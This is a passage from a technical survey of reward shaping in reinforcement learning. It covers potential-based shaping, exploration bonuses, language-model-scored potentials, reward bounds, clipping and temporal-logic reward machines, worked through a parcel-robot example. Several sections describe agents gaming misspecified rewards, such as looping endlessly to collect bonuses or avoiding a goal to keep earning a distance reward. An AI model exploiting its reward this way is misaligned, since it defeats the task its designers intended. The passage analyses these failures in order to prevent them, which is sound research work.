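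The experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, and the advice rewarded every move to the right or down. Agents that received this reward directly got worse over time because they found a loop that gave them endless reward. Agents that used the learned potentials reached the goal sooner than agents without advice.

There is reason to doubt the guarantee, because if F equals R† on average, the agent is in effect training on R + R†, and an arbitrary R† can change the optimal policy. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, located the error in the proof. The potential at the time of the choice, Φₜ(s, a), remains after the cancellation. It equals Φ₀(s, a) for the first action of training, but the table changes after that.

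We can check this with the flat bonus of 0.5 for every pick-up. If the robot keeps looping, the second table settles at −2.63 for picking up, −2.37 for putting down and 0 for delivering. The shaping reward is then 0.9 × (−2.37) + 2.63 = 0.5 for every pick-up and 0 for every put-down. This is the same as the original bonus, so the robot keeps looping. Adding the current potentials back lowers the value of putting the parcel down from 2.37 to 0 and leaves delivery at 1, so delivering is again the better choice.

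The 2015 tests used only good advice, so they couldn't reveal the error. Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice on a 2 × 2 grid, where the expert rewarded every move away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the original method failed to settle on the optimal policy, even with more exploration. With the current potential added back, it found the optimal policy.

With good advice, the corrected agent unexpectedly learned more slowly than an agent with no advice at all. Positive advice makes the learned potentials more and more negative. The correction adds the latest potential, which is lower than the one used to compute the shaping reward, so the actions that the expert recommends look worse than they should.

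As an alternative, Behboudian and colleagues leave the reward alone. Their method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), learns Q from the task reward only and keeps the advice in a separate table. The agent picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a set number of episodes. After that the advice has no influence, and the usual convergence results apply. PIES learned faster than an unadvised agent when the advice was good, and found the optimal policy when it was bad. However, the experimenters tuned the number of episodes separately for each kind of advice. On the small grid they used 50 for good advice and 5 for bad, and a designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose in this way.

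### Bonuses for exploration

Bonuses for novelty or surprise, known as intrinsic motivation, are among the most common extra rewards in current systems. They depend on what the agent has already seen, so no fixed potential over states describes them. They can also distract an agent badly. In one well-known case, a bonus for unpredictable observations kept an agent watching a screen of flashing random images.

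Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, allow the potential to depend on anything, including the agent's whole history, and ask what the cancellation then requires. For an episode that ends at step N, the shaping rewards from step t onwards add up to

γ^(N−t) Φ_N − Φₜ

Their condition is that the expected value of this expression does not depend on the action at step t. Grześ's repair satisfies it by setting Φ_N to zero and letting Φₜ depend only on the state. But both terms may depend on the action if the two effects cancel out, which allows exploration bonuses.

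The resulting method gives the bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtracts them all. With the flat bonus, the parcel robot receives 0.5 for picking up the parcel, and the last step subtracts 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, to allow for the delay. Delivery is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.56), or 0.9, the same as without the bonus. The robot cannot increase its total by collecting bonuses, because the last step cancels them. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions. Most novelty bonuses satisfy this, but "empowerment", which values a state for what the agent could do from there, does not.

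A large deduction at the end of an episode can mislead the agent, which may learn to avoid the states where episodes end, including the goal. The deduction also grows with the time since the bonus was given. With γ = 0.99, an agent that receives a bonus at the start of a 640-step episode loses about 615 times that amount at the end. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tried a version that subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that both the adjusted bonuses and the final deduction average zero.

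They compared the versions in DoorKey-8×8, with a bonus of α for the first visit to a position in an episode, α/2 for the second visit and so on. The table shows the average number of steps per episode after training and, in brackets, the number of training steps until convergence, in millions. Episodes stop after 640 steps, so a figure near 635 means the agent rarely reached the goal.

| Bonus | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
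|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 (2.95) | 634.8 (never) | 634.8 (never) |
| Uncorrected | 37.3 (1.46) | 60.5 (2.88) | 62.0 (6.07) |
| Repaid at the end | 37.1 (2.29) | 635.9 (never) | 634.7 (never) |
| Repaid, average subtracted | 36.4 (1.67) | 51.8 (1.67) | 51.2 (1.26) |

Forbes and colleagues prove that both corrected versions of the bonus preserve the optimal policies, yet in two of the three settings only one of them learned to reach the goal. In those two settings, the uncorrected bonus did better than the simpler corrected version, despite having no such proof. In a second task, where the agent walks along the edge of a cliff, it failed to reach the goal with either an uncorrected novelty bonus or the simpler corrected version. With the version that subtracts the average, it did as well as with no bonus. The theorem guarantees that the corrections leave the optimal policies unchanged,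 but for these agents the timing of the bonus and its correction mattered at least as much.

### Potentials scored by a language model

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* applies the theorem to a system in which a language model splits a task into subgoals. At each step, the model gives a score from 0 to 1 for how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal g. The potential Φ(s, g) is a constant times this score. The paper's main proposition is that shaping with any such bounded potential leaves the optimal policies unchanged, however wrong the scores are. This guarantee would be valuable because nobody can check the model's score for every state. But the proof has two gaps, both concerning conditions already identified by Grześ and by Devlin and Kudenko.

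The first gap appears in the paper's numerical test. An agent can go forward from s0 to s1 and then to s2, where the episode ends with a reward of 1. It can also "stay", which gives a reward of −0.1 and returns it to s0. With γ = 0.9, going forward twice is worth 0.9. The paper then sets the potential to 1 in every state and reports a shaped value of 0.71. It attributes the change to the offset −Φ(s0) plus a remainder that vanishes.

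The offset alone would give 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The reported value is higher by 0.81, which equals the boundary term 0.9² × 1. The proof assumes infinite runs, where this term vanishes, but the test stops at s2 and leaves the potential of s2 in the sum.

All four potentials in the test happen to preserve the optimal policy, but it is easy to find one that does not. If Φ(s2) = −20 and the other potentials are zero, going forward twice is worth

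0.9 + 0.81 × (−20) = −15.3

An agent that stays in s0 forever gets a return of −1, and one that moves back and forth between s0 and s1 gets about −0.47. Both returns are much higher than the return for finishing the task. The proposition would hold in this example if the agent remained in s2 and kept receiving shaping rewards of 2 per step, which have a total discounted value of 16.2 from s0. If the episode ends at s2, the proposition needs Φ(s2) = 0 instead, and there is no reason to expect a language model to give a completed task a score of zero.

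The other gap concerns the change from one subgoal to the next. The paper treats the pair (s, g) as the state, so the theorem calls for a shaping reward of γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), where g′ is the subgoal after the step. Both the definition and the algorithm in the paper use the old subgoal on both sides:

γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

Within a subgoal the two are the same. Each time the subgoal changes, the paper's version leaves an extra

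γ[Φ(s′, g) − Φ(s′, g′)]

in the sum. When the agent completes a subgoal, its score for the old one is high and its score for the new one is usually low, so the extra amounts to a bonus for completing subgoals.

For the parcel robot, this brings back the loop. Suppose the subgoals are "pick up the parcel" and "deliver the parcel", and the potential is 0.5 once the robot has completed "pick up the parcel" and zero otherwise. Picking up the parcel then earns 0.45, which is never subtracted later because the subgoal has changed by the time the robot leaves s1. If the robot puts the parcel down and the planner immediately replans, "pick up the parcel" becomes the subgoal again and the next pick-up earns another 0.45. The loop is worth 0.45/0.19, or about 2.37, while delivery is worth 0.45 + 0.9 = 1.35.

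Using the new subgoal in the arrival term fixes this, for the same reason that Devlin and Kudenko's method subtracts, when the agent leaves a state, the potential computed when it arrived. The program should also store each score and reuse it when the agent leaves the state, since a language model may score the same state differently the second time. The paper's training experiment ran without shaping, because scoring every step on an ordinary processor would have taken weeks, so it could not have revealed either problem.

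### Scoring whole responses

The boundary term matters even more when the learner is a language model. Group relative policy optimisation, a common method for training these models on mathematics, samples several answers to the same prompt and gives each a single score, often 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if not. It then subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Answers that score above the mean become more likely.

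Suppose we add potential-based shaping to training that scores whole responses and subtracts the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. The state is the text so far, there is no discounting, and the potential is zero at the end of every answer. The shaping rewards for each answer then add up to −Φ(prompt), which is the same for all answers in the group, so subtracting the average removes them completely. Shaping of this kind therefore cannot speed up the training. An extra score that does change the comparison between answers must depend on which answer the model gave, and then the cancellation argument does not guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same.

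Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, add such a score. They train a separate model to judge the quality of the reasoning behind an answer, convert its judgement to a number q between 0 and 1, and use the reward

r = v × (1 − α + αq)

where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With their choice of α = 0.2, wrong answers earn 0 and correct answers earn between 0.8 and 1. They state as a theorem that this preserves the set of optimal policies for v alone.

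The reward r does not preserve the whole set of optimal policies. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, with q = 0.9 and q = 0.5. Under v both earn 1, so a model that always gives either of them is optimal. Under r they earn 0.98 and 0.90, so only the first is optimal. However, if the model can choose any answer and at least one correct answer exists, every policy that is optimal for r is also optimal for v, because the worst correct answer still earns more than a wrong one.

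Even the weaker statement can fail for a model that cannot answer every question correctly. For example, one policy might be correct 95% of the time with q = 0.1, and another 80% of the time with q = 0.95. Their average rewards are 0.95 × 0.82 = 0.779 and 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.792, so the less accurate policy earns more. Potential-based shaping with a zero boundary term could not reverse the order of two such policies.

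The added score also has more influence than one would expect from α = 0.2. If a group consists of two correct answers with rewards of 0.98 and 0.90, dividing by the standard deviation makes the difference between them count as much as the difference between a correct answer and a wrong one. That may be why the method works. Zhang and colleagues report average gains of up to 3.9 percentage points over training on correctness alone. But the gains come from a reward that scores some correct answers higher than others, which an invariant reward could not do.

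Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, connect their rewards to potentials more cautiously. They train a language model to write proofs for Lean, which checks mathematical proofs step by step. If a proof fails, the steps before the first error earn one fixed reward, and the failing step and all later steps earn another. They call this "a discrete approximation" of potential-based shaping. The potential would be the probability that the partial proof can still become a valid one, and it would be zero after an error.

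The theorem does not cover an approximation of this kind. Kim and Yun do not add up rewards over the rest of the proof, because training became unstable when they did, and without that sum nothing cancels. The only amount they subtract from each step's reward is the share of the group's proofs that succeeded. On a hard theorem, where this share is close to zero, a positive reward for error-free steps would therefore encourage every valid step in a failed proof, including those that bring the proof no closer to completion.

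## What can be proved from a limit on total reward

Most bonuses designers use do not cancel over an episode, but a designer can still limit how much of them the agent collects. The limit can apply to the shaping reward at each step, to the total shaping reward in an episode, or to the total reward in an episode, including the task reward. A limit on either total is a global reward bound. A limit on total shaping reward limits how much task return the agent can lose. A limit on each step gives a much weaker guarantee, and a limit on total reward gives none by itself.

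### From a limit on the total to a limit on the loss

Let J(π) be the task return of a policy π and S(π) its total discounted shaping reward, both from the same starting state. Its return under shaping is J(π) + S(π). If π* is the best policy for the task and π′ is the best one under shaping, then

J(π′) + S(π′) ≥ J(π*) + S(π*)

and therefore

J(π*) − J(π′) ≤ S(π′) − S(π*)

The left side is the task return the agent loses because of shaping. If every policy's total shaping reward lies between 0 and B, the right side is at most B. If the totals lie between −B and B, the loss can reach 2B, because π′ may receive B while π* receives −B.

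The argument applies to any bonus F, including one that comes from a language model or depends on everything the agent has done so far, as long as the limit holds for every policy. If training stops at a policy whose shaped return is within δ of the best, the loss grows by at most δ.

We can't improve the bound without further information. Suppose one policy has a task return of 1 and collects no bonus, while another has a task return of 0.6 and collects a bonus of 0.4. Both have a shaped return of 1, so the agent may choose the second and lose the full 0.4 in task return.

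The bound also implies that if B is smaller than the gap between the best task return and the next best, the best policy under shaping must be optimal for the task, because any other policy loses at least that gap. (The gap counts only policies that don't randomise, since a policy that randomises can make mistakes rarely enough to be as close to optimal as we like.) When several policies tie for the best task return, the bonus may still favour one of them, so the others may stop being optimal under shaping, which can't happen with potentials.

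### Why a limit on each step is weak

Suppose that the shaping reward at each step lies between −ε and ε. Over a long run it can add up to

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

so the loss can be as large as 2ε/(1 − γ). *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) proves this bound for any two reward functions that differ by at most ε at each step. For the parcel robot, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the bound is 10. The whole task is worth only 0.9, so this tells us nothing.

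*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves that if the best action's Q-value in every state exceeds the next best by at least ι, the optimal policy stays the same for any ε below ι(1 − γ)/2. In s1, delivering is worth 1 and putting the parcel down 0.81, so ι = 0.19 and the guarantee holds for ε below 0.0095. The robot's best policy in fact stays the same with a flat pick-up bonus of up to about 0.21, more than twenty times that limit. The limit is so strict because it must also cover shaping that adds reward at every step of a bad policy and subtracts it at every step of a good one.

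Some designers shrink the bonus as training goes on. In *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), the limit on the bonus falls linearly to zero over a set number of epochs, after which every policy's shaped return equals its task return. The paper adds that lowering the limit does not undo earlier updates. An agent that learned to loop while the bonus was large still has to unlearn that behavior.

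Short episodes help too, since shaping rewards of at most ε over N steps cannot add up to more than Nε. In *Hindsight Memory-PRM*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to decide what to store in its memory, with about 37 decisions per episode. The reward for each decision includes a learned critic's score multiplied by a weight that falls during training, so the limit on the critic's influence tightens. The reward also includes credit for stored entries that later support correct answers and a penalty for omissions, which that limit does not cover. A full comparison with the task reward, the share of questions answered correctly, would have to count these as well.

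### A bonus that the robot can earn once

Now let the parcel robot receive 0.5 for its first pick-up in each episode and nothing for later ones. No policy can collect more than 0.5 in shaping reward, so the best policy under shaping loses at most 0.5 of task return. A robot that never delivers loses 0.9, so we can rule that out. But a robot that puts the parcel down once, picks it up again and then delivers it has a task return of 0.9³ = 0.729, a loss of 0.171, which the bound allows.

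With this bonus the robot will in fact deliver at once. Picking up is its only option in s0, so every policy collects the same 0.5 and the bonus cannot affect the choice. But the bound depends only on the size of the bonus, so it also holds if the designer instead gives 0.5 the first time the robot puts the parcel down.

| Policy | Task return | With 0.5 for the first pick-up | With 0.5 for the first put-down |
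|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver at once | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| One wasted loop, then deliver | 0.729 | 1.229 | 1.179 |
| Never deliver | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

In the last column, the robot does best by wasting one loop. The bound alone rules this out only if the total is less than 0.171. With the put-down bonus, the best policy changes at exactly this total, because a bonus of 0.19, worth 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.171 from s0, makes the wasted loop and immediate delivery equally good.

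Wang and colleagues draw the same distinction for the rewards their language model wrote. A bonus for reaching a milestone once cannot build up, but it can still change which runs the agent prefers. A bonus at every step is worse because it can favour longer episodes or a later finish.

A once-only bonus also requires a larger state. Putting the parcel down in s1 now earns 0.5 the first time and 0 afterwards, so the reward no longer depends only on s, a and s′. The designer has to add a record to the state of whether the robot has received the bonus. The robot needs this record to follow its best policy in the last column, where it puts the parcel down on its first visit to s1 and delivers it on the second. With n such bonuses, there can be 2ⁿ combinations to record.

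### Limits on the whole reward

A limit on R + F can leave the effect of a bad bonus unchanged. With the flat bonus of 0.5 for every pick-up, the endless loop was worth 2.63 and delivery 1.4. If we divide all rewards by ten, no policy can collect more than about 0.26, but the loop is still worth more than delivery (0.263 against 0.14). Rescaling preserves optimal policies, including one that exploits a mistake in the reward.

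If the robot can collect at most 1 in total reward per episode, the loop and delivery are both worth 1 under the flat bonus. The cap removes the robot's reason to prefer the loop but doesn't give it a reason to prefer delivery.

Capping each reward separately (clipping) can change the optimal policy even when the original reward was correct. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure reward of 1 and a 40% chance of 3. The gamble is better because it is worth 1.2 on average. If the designer caps rewards at 1, the gamble is worth only 0.4 on average, and the sure reward becomes the better choice.

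Reward clipping became common through *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which trained neural networks to play seven video games. Because scores differ greatly between games, the training program replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. This made it easier to use one learning rate for all the games, but the paper acknowledged that the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) gives the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost at least 100, but both earn the same reward after clipping. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes the result as a reward that the agent can observe only in part. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that if all the nonzero rewards in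 a game are larger than 1, the agent maximises how often it scores rather than how much.

*Return-based Scaling* (2021) reports that clipping rewards makes some Atari games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve, but that overall results tend to be good because scoring often usually leads to a high score. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, agents did worse in some games when the true rewards were restored. Clipping can therefore help an agent learn, but no theorem guarantees that it preserves the original task. It also doesn't limit the total reward, since an agent that has found a repeatable way to score can keep collecting 1 each time.

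### Bonuses that only failed runs keep

*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) combines a limit on total reward with exact cancellation. Its agents follow instructions in a grid world, such as "put the red ball next to the green key", and receive a task reward only on success. ELLA adds a bonus λ when the agent completes a simpler instruction that seems relevant, such as "go to the red ball". The agent can earn each bonus only once per episode, so it can't keep collecting reward by repeating an instruction, as the bicycle agent did by riding in circles.

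If the agent completes the whole task, the program subtracts all the bonuses at the last step, adjusted for discounting. Every successful run then has the same return as it would without shaping. A failed run keeps its bonuses. Mirchandani and colleagues could have subtracted bonuses from failed runs too, as Forbes and colleagues later did, but those runs would then return zero and the agent would learn less from them.

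They therefore have to make sure that failing never pays better than succeeding. If there are n simpler instructions, a failed run collects at most nλ. An optimal run succeeds by the time limit H at the latest, and its return is then at least γ^H r, where r is the reward for succeeding at that moment. The condition is

λ < γ^H r / n

For the parcel robot, n is 1 and r is 1. With a time limit of 20 steps, λ must be below about 0.12. A designer who knows that the robot can deliver in two steps can use H = 2, which raises the limit to 0.81 and allows a bonus of 0.5 for the first pick-up. Immediate delivery is then worth 0.9, delivery after one wasted loop is worth 0.729, and failure is worth at most 0.5. The subtraction restores the exact differences between successful runs, so the wasted loop is no longer a concern.

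Without such knowledge, the limit on λ can be very low. One task allows 128 steps and has 36 simpler instructions, with γ = 0.99. Success earns a reward of 2 at the last step and nearly 20 early on. The limit is then about 0.015, which may be too small to guide the agent. Mirchandani and colleagues suggest raising the limit by better estimating how long the task takes or how many of the instructions are available.

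The proof adds the episode's history to the state so that the reward can depend on which bonuses the agent has already earned. It covers only states from which the agent can still complete the task in time. It also compares runs one at a time, as if each policy either succeeded or failed, which is a problem when outcomes are uncertain.

Suppose the parcel robot has a time limit of seven steps and a bonus of 0.4 for the first pick-up, which is below the limit of 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. After the pick-up, it can take a safe route that delivers the parcel at the seventh step, for a return of 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. It can also throw the parcel, which delivers it immediately half the time and otherwise loses it and ends the episode. Throwing has a task return of 0.45, so the safe route is better. With ELLA's rewards, the safe route is still worth 0.53, but throwing is worth 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65 because the robot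 keeps the bonus when it fails. The general bound still holds, since choosing to throw loses only about 0.08 of task return and the bonus is at most 0.4.

### A limit against endless loops

Chitra (2025), in *Reasoning without Regret*, studies how to turn a single reward for a correct answer into rewards for the steps of a language model's reasoning. If an agent can stay in a state that pays r at every step, it collects r/(1 − γ). To make reaching the target better than this by more than ε, Chitra requires

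r < (1 − γ)(V − ε)

where V is the optimal value at the target. For the parcel robot we can take V = 0.9, the value of delivery from s0, and ε = 0, which gives a limit of 0.09. This is less than the 0.21 that we found for the pick-up bonus, partly because the robot can pick the parcel up only on every second step.

V must be the value from the state where the agent can loop. With a discount factor of 0.9, going to a target worth 1 that is ten steps away is worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, while staying put forever for 0.09 per step is worth 0.9.

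Chitra's statement of the result has a more basic problem. Only the states in which the agent can loop give any reward, so no policy can collect more than r/(1 − γ). V therefore cannot exceed that amount, and the condition can never hold. The limit makes sense only if V comes from a separate task reward whose size does not depend on r.

The same difficulty affects the algorithm that Chitra builds on this limit. It multiplies all rewards by a factor λ and requires

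λ < (1 − γ)J / r_max

where r_max is the largest reward before scaling and J is the best return after scaling. But J can be at most λr_max/(1 − γ), so the right side never exceeds λ. A common factor cannot remove a loop, for the same reason that dividing the parcel robot's rewards by ten did not.

### Potentials that can only rise

The limit can also apply to training as a whole. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) uses a potential that depends on everything the agent has observed since training began, never falls and has an upper limit. One example is the number of different places the agent has ever visited. The potential does not return to zero between episodes, so there is a boundary term.

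Their proof compares policies over an episode of N steps. Shaping subtracts the same starting potential from every policy's return and adds γ^N times the potential that the policy ends with. Because the potential never falls and has an upper limit, after some point in training it can rise by less than ε in total. From then on, the learner can gain less than ε by raising the potential, so a policy that is optimal under shaping loses less than ε of task return.

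This holds for any ε, but only once the potential has settled, and the theorem gives no time by which that will happen. An agent that has found nothing new for a long time may still be about to find something.

The proof also needs episodes of equal length. Suppose the parcel robot's potential is 0 until its first pick-up in all of training and 1 from then on. That pick-up earns 0.9, and every later step earns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, whatever the robot does. This penalty is the same for every policy when episodes have equal length, but if delivery ends the episode, the robot can avoid some of it by delivering early. That is harmless here, but if the potential had risen from −3 to −2, every later step would earn 0.2. As we saw earlier, that constant makes the endless loop worth 2 and delivery only 1.28. When an episode ends early, Lidayan and colleagues therefore add the shaping rewards for the missing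 steps to the reward for the last step.

They tested the idea on a car that has to reach a flag on a hill but lacks the power to drive straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope. When rewarded for its distance from the bottom of the valley, the car learned to avoid the flag and keep collecting that reward. Using the same distance as an ordinary potential prevented this but did not speed up learning, possibly because the car lost the added reward whenever it rolled back down. When the potential was instead a slightly smoothed version of the greatest distance reached so far in training, the car learned to reach the flag sooner than without shaping.

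### Bounds compared with potentials

The inequality at the start of this section also covers potential-based shaping. With a potential that is zero at the end of every episode, S(π′) and S(π*) are both −Φ(x₀), so the loss is zero. If Φ(x₀) were 10 and we knew only that the totals lie between −10 and 10, we would have to allow for a loss of up to 20.

A bound is therefore a poor substitute for a potential when a potential can express the designer's advice. A bound is useful for bonuses whose total depends on what the agent does. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* also accepts any bonus and preserves the optimal policies exactly, but its ideal correction requires two quantities that are usually unavailable, the optimal values under the task reward and the largest bonus that an optimal policy can collect. Limiting the loss to B requires neither, because the designer only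 has to enforce the bound B.

To show that the loss is zero, the designer must also know the gap between the best policy and the next best. In long tasks this gap can be tiny. If the parcel robot's route takes 50 steps, delivery is worth 0.9⁴⁹ ≈ 0.0057, and a two-step detour lowers this value by only about 0.0011. A bonus small enough to rule out every such detour may be too small to help. For many purposes, ruling out total failure is enough, and here that would allow a bonus about five times as large.

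Designers can also combine the two methods. Adding a potential that is zero at the end to a bonus with a total between 0 and B leaves the largest possible loss at B. For example, the parcel robot could receive a large potential for carrying the parcel and a one-time bonus worth less than 0.171, and immediate delivery would still be its best policy.

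## What temporal-logic rules can restrict

Potentials and bounds protect the task return, but they do not stop the robot from knocking people over on its way to the customer. The designer can restrict behaviour by writing a temporal-logic rule and either turning it into reward or using it to block actions.

### From a sentence to an automaton

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to the usual "and" (∧) and "not" (¬). F a means that a holds now or at some later step, and G a means that it holds at every step from now on. X a means that a holds at the next step. Finally, a U b means that b holds at some point and a holds until then. Suppose the parcel robot must eventually hold the parcel and then eventually deliver it, and must never collide with anything. The formula is

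F(carrying ∧ F delivered) ∧ G ¬collision

LTL was originally defined for runs that never end. Training episodes do end, so many researchers use LTLf, a version for finite runs with the same operators.

Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, turn such formulas into reward machines. The first step is to convert the formula into a finite automaton. For the parcel rule we can do this by hand. The delivery half needs three states: the robot has not yet held the parcel, it has held it, or it has delivered it. The collision half needs two, for whether a collision has happened. That makes six combinations, but nothing can make up for a collision, so we can merge the three that include one into a single failure state q×. (We assume that "carrying" is false once the parcel is delivered, so the two facts never hold together.)

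| Automaton state | Reads "carrying" | Reads "delivered" | Reads neither | Reads "collision" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0: not yet held | q1 | q0 | q0 | q× |
| q1: held | q1 | q2 | q1 | q× |
| q2: delivered | episode ends | | | |
| q×: failed | q× | q× | q× | q× |

If the robot picks the parcel up, puts it down, picks it up again and delivers it, the automaton moves to q1 at the first pickup, stays there until the delivery, and then moves to q2. Putting the parcel down doesn't return the automaton to q0, because the robot has already held the parcel.

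Software can do this conversion for any formula, but in the worst case the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Camacho and colleagues say that existing tools nevertheless work well in practice. If the designer uses several formulas, the numbers of states multiply, so combining three automata with four states each can require up to 64 states.

### How a reward machine pays for progress

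The second step is to attach rewards to the automaton's moves. For the parcel robot, the move from q1 to q2 earns 1 and every other move earns 0, which gives the same task reward as before. Camacho and colleagues prove that their construction always gives exactly the reward specified by the formulas. It gives the reward whenever the history so far satisfies a formula, so an agent whose episode continues after success could collect the reward again. In their example of a robot that fetches coffee, the formula needs an extra clause to prevent this.

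The learner then needs to see the automaton state as well as the environment state. *Lecture 2* by Alechina and Logan describes the combined process, whose states are pairs such as (s0, q0) for a robot that has never held the parcel and (s0, q1) for one that has put it down. The reward may depend on the whole history, but in the combined process it depends only on the current pair and the next step. The combined process is therefore an ordinary Markov decision process, so any standard learning algorithm will work on it.

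The automaton state also records whether the robot has collected a once-only bonus. If the designer adds 0.5 for the move from q0 to q1, the robot can collect it only once, because no move leads back to q0. The endless loop is then worth 0.5, instead of 2.63 with a flat bonus. If the automaton returned to q0 whenever the robot put the parcel down, the robot could again collect the bonus each time around the loop.

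A learner can also use the reward machine to work out what each step would have earned in every automaton state, and learn from all of these cases at once. For example, a robot that drives to the customer without a parcel also learns how to get there with one.

### Potentials over automaton states

If a reward machine gives reward only on completion, the reward is still sparse. Camacho and colleagues therefore compute a potential from the machine. They treat its states as a small decision process in which the agent can choose any move, and calculate the value v of each state. For the parcel rule with γ = 0.9, v is 0.9 in q0, 1 in q1 and 0 in q2 and q×. The combined process is an ordinary decision process and the final states have zero potential, so the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell applies and the shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

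Camacho and colleagues use Φ = −v instead of the natural choice, Φ = v. The table compares the shaping rewards for a robot in a larger building, where it has to drive to the parcel and the customer.

| Step | Φ = v | Φ = −v |
|---|---|---|
| Drive around before the pick-up | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| First pick-up | 0 | 0 |
| Drive around or put down after it | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Deliver | −1 | 1 |
| Collide after the pick-up | −1 | 1 |

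With their choice, a collision earns a shaping reward of 1. They point out the same effect in the coffee task, where stepping on a forbidden decoration earns a positive reward. The best policy is still safe, because the shaping raises every return from the start by 0.9. In the three-state task, the return for delivering at once rises from 0.9 to 1.8, and the returns for looping forever and for colliding at once both rise from 0 to 0.9. But early in training, before the robot has found the customer, a collision earns more reward than anything else it has tried. Setting Φ = v avoids this and keeps the guarantee.

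Even so, their shaping brought large improvements, averaged over 30 runs, in two of three test environments, both grid worlds with tables of Q-values. In the third, where a neural network steered an agent towards moving balls, shaping made no difference. A potential over automaton states gives the agent no information about where to go, since every step before the pick-up earns the same amount whichever way the robot drives.

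For tasks that never end, designers may prefer to maximise the average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* extends reward shaping based on temporal-logic advice to this case and proves, under standard assumptions, that the learner can still learn the policy that is optimal under the original reward.

### A penalty has a price

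The simplest way to discourage collisions is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each one. Suppose the robot is holding the parcel and can either deliver it immediately by a shortcut on which it hits a shelf, or take a detour and deliver it five steps later. The detour is worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. With a penalty of 0.3, the shortcut is worth 0.7, so the robot hits the shelf. A penalty above 0.41 prevents this, but the penalty has to exceed 4.1 if only one shortcut in ten ends in a collision, or if the collision is certain but delivery earns 10 instead of 1.

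Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2025), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, calculate how much weight a rule needs. Their agent maximises its task return plus λ times a score for satisfying the rule. They assume that every policy without the best possible score falls short of it by more than some amount ε. If the task reward per step lies between R_min and R_max, the rule takes priority whenever

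λ > (R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ))

An agent can gain at most (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ) in task return by neglecting the rule, and it loses more than λε. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, λ must exceed 100. This is the bound on shaping rewards with the roles exchanged, and it has the same weaknesses because the designer rarely knows ε and randomised policies may leave no gap.

Shah and colleagues therefore tuned λ by trial. A weight that is somewhat too small can leave a rule with no visible effect. In one test, an agent had to keep visiting three coloured regions while avoiding a fourth, and could collect extra reward elsewhere. With λ at 100 and 200, it completed an average of zero rounds of the three regions and collected rewards of 63 and 70, respectively. With λ at 300, it completed an average of 2.0 rounds and its reward fell to 37.

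### Restraining bolts

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) describes a separate module that monitors an agent and adds reward when the agent satisfies LTLf rules. The module, called a restraining bolt after the *Star Wars* device that keeps droids from misbehaving, may have sensors that the agent lacks. In one example, a robot that cannot recognise guests serves drinks at a party. The bolt tracks each guest's age and what they have received, so it can reward the robot for serving every guest one drink and one snack without giving alcohol to minors. The robot observes only its own state, the rewards and the current automaton state.

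De Giacomo and colleagues prove that learning under a bolt reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning on pairs of agent state and automaton state. In their experiments, two different agents learned under the same bolt to clear the bricks in the video game Breakout from left to right, although neither could see the bricks.

The reduction is sound only if the robot's state and the automaton's state together contain everything relevant to what happens next. The proof drops the bolt's own observations from the transition probabilities because the next automaton state depends only on the current one and the new labels. But the current observations may help to predict the new labels. If only the bolt's camera shows whether somebody is standing in the corridor, the chance of a collision depends on something that neither state contains. The best policy may then have to remember earlier steps, such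 as whether the robot passed somebody walking that way.

Even when the restraining bolt is sound, the robot learns to maximise the sum of the task reward and the bolt's reward. A large enough task reward can outweigh the bolt's, just as it can outweigh a penalty. De Giacomo and colleagues state that they do not guarantee compliance during or after training, and that some rules may be impossible to satisfy. They contrast their method with shielding, which does enforce the rule.

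### Shields

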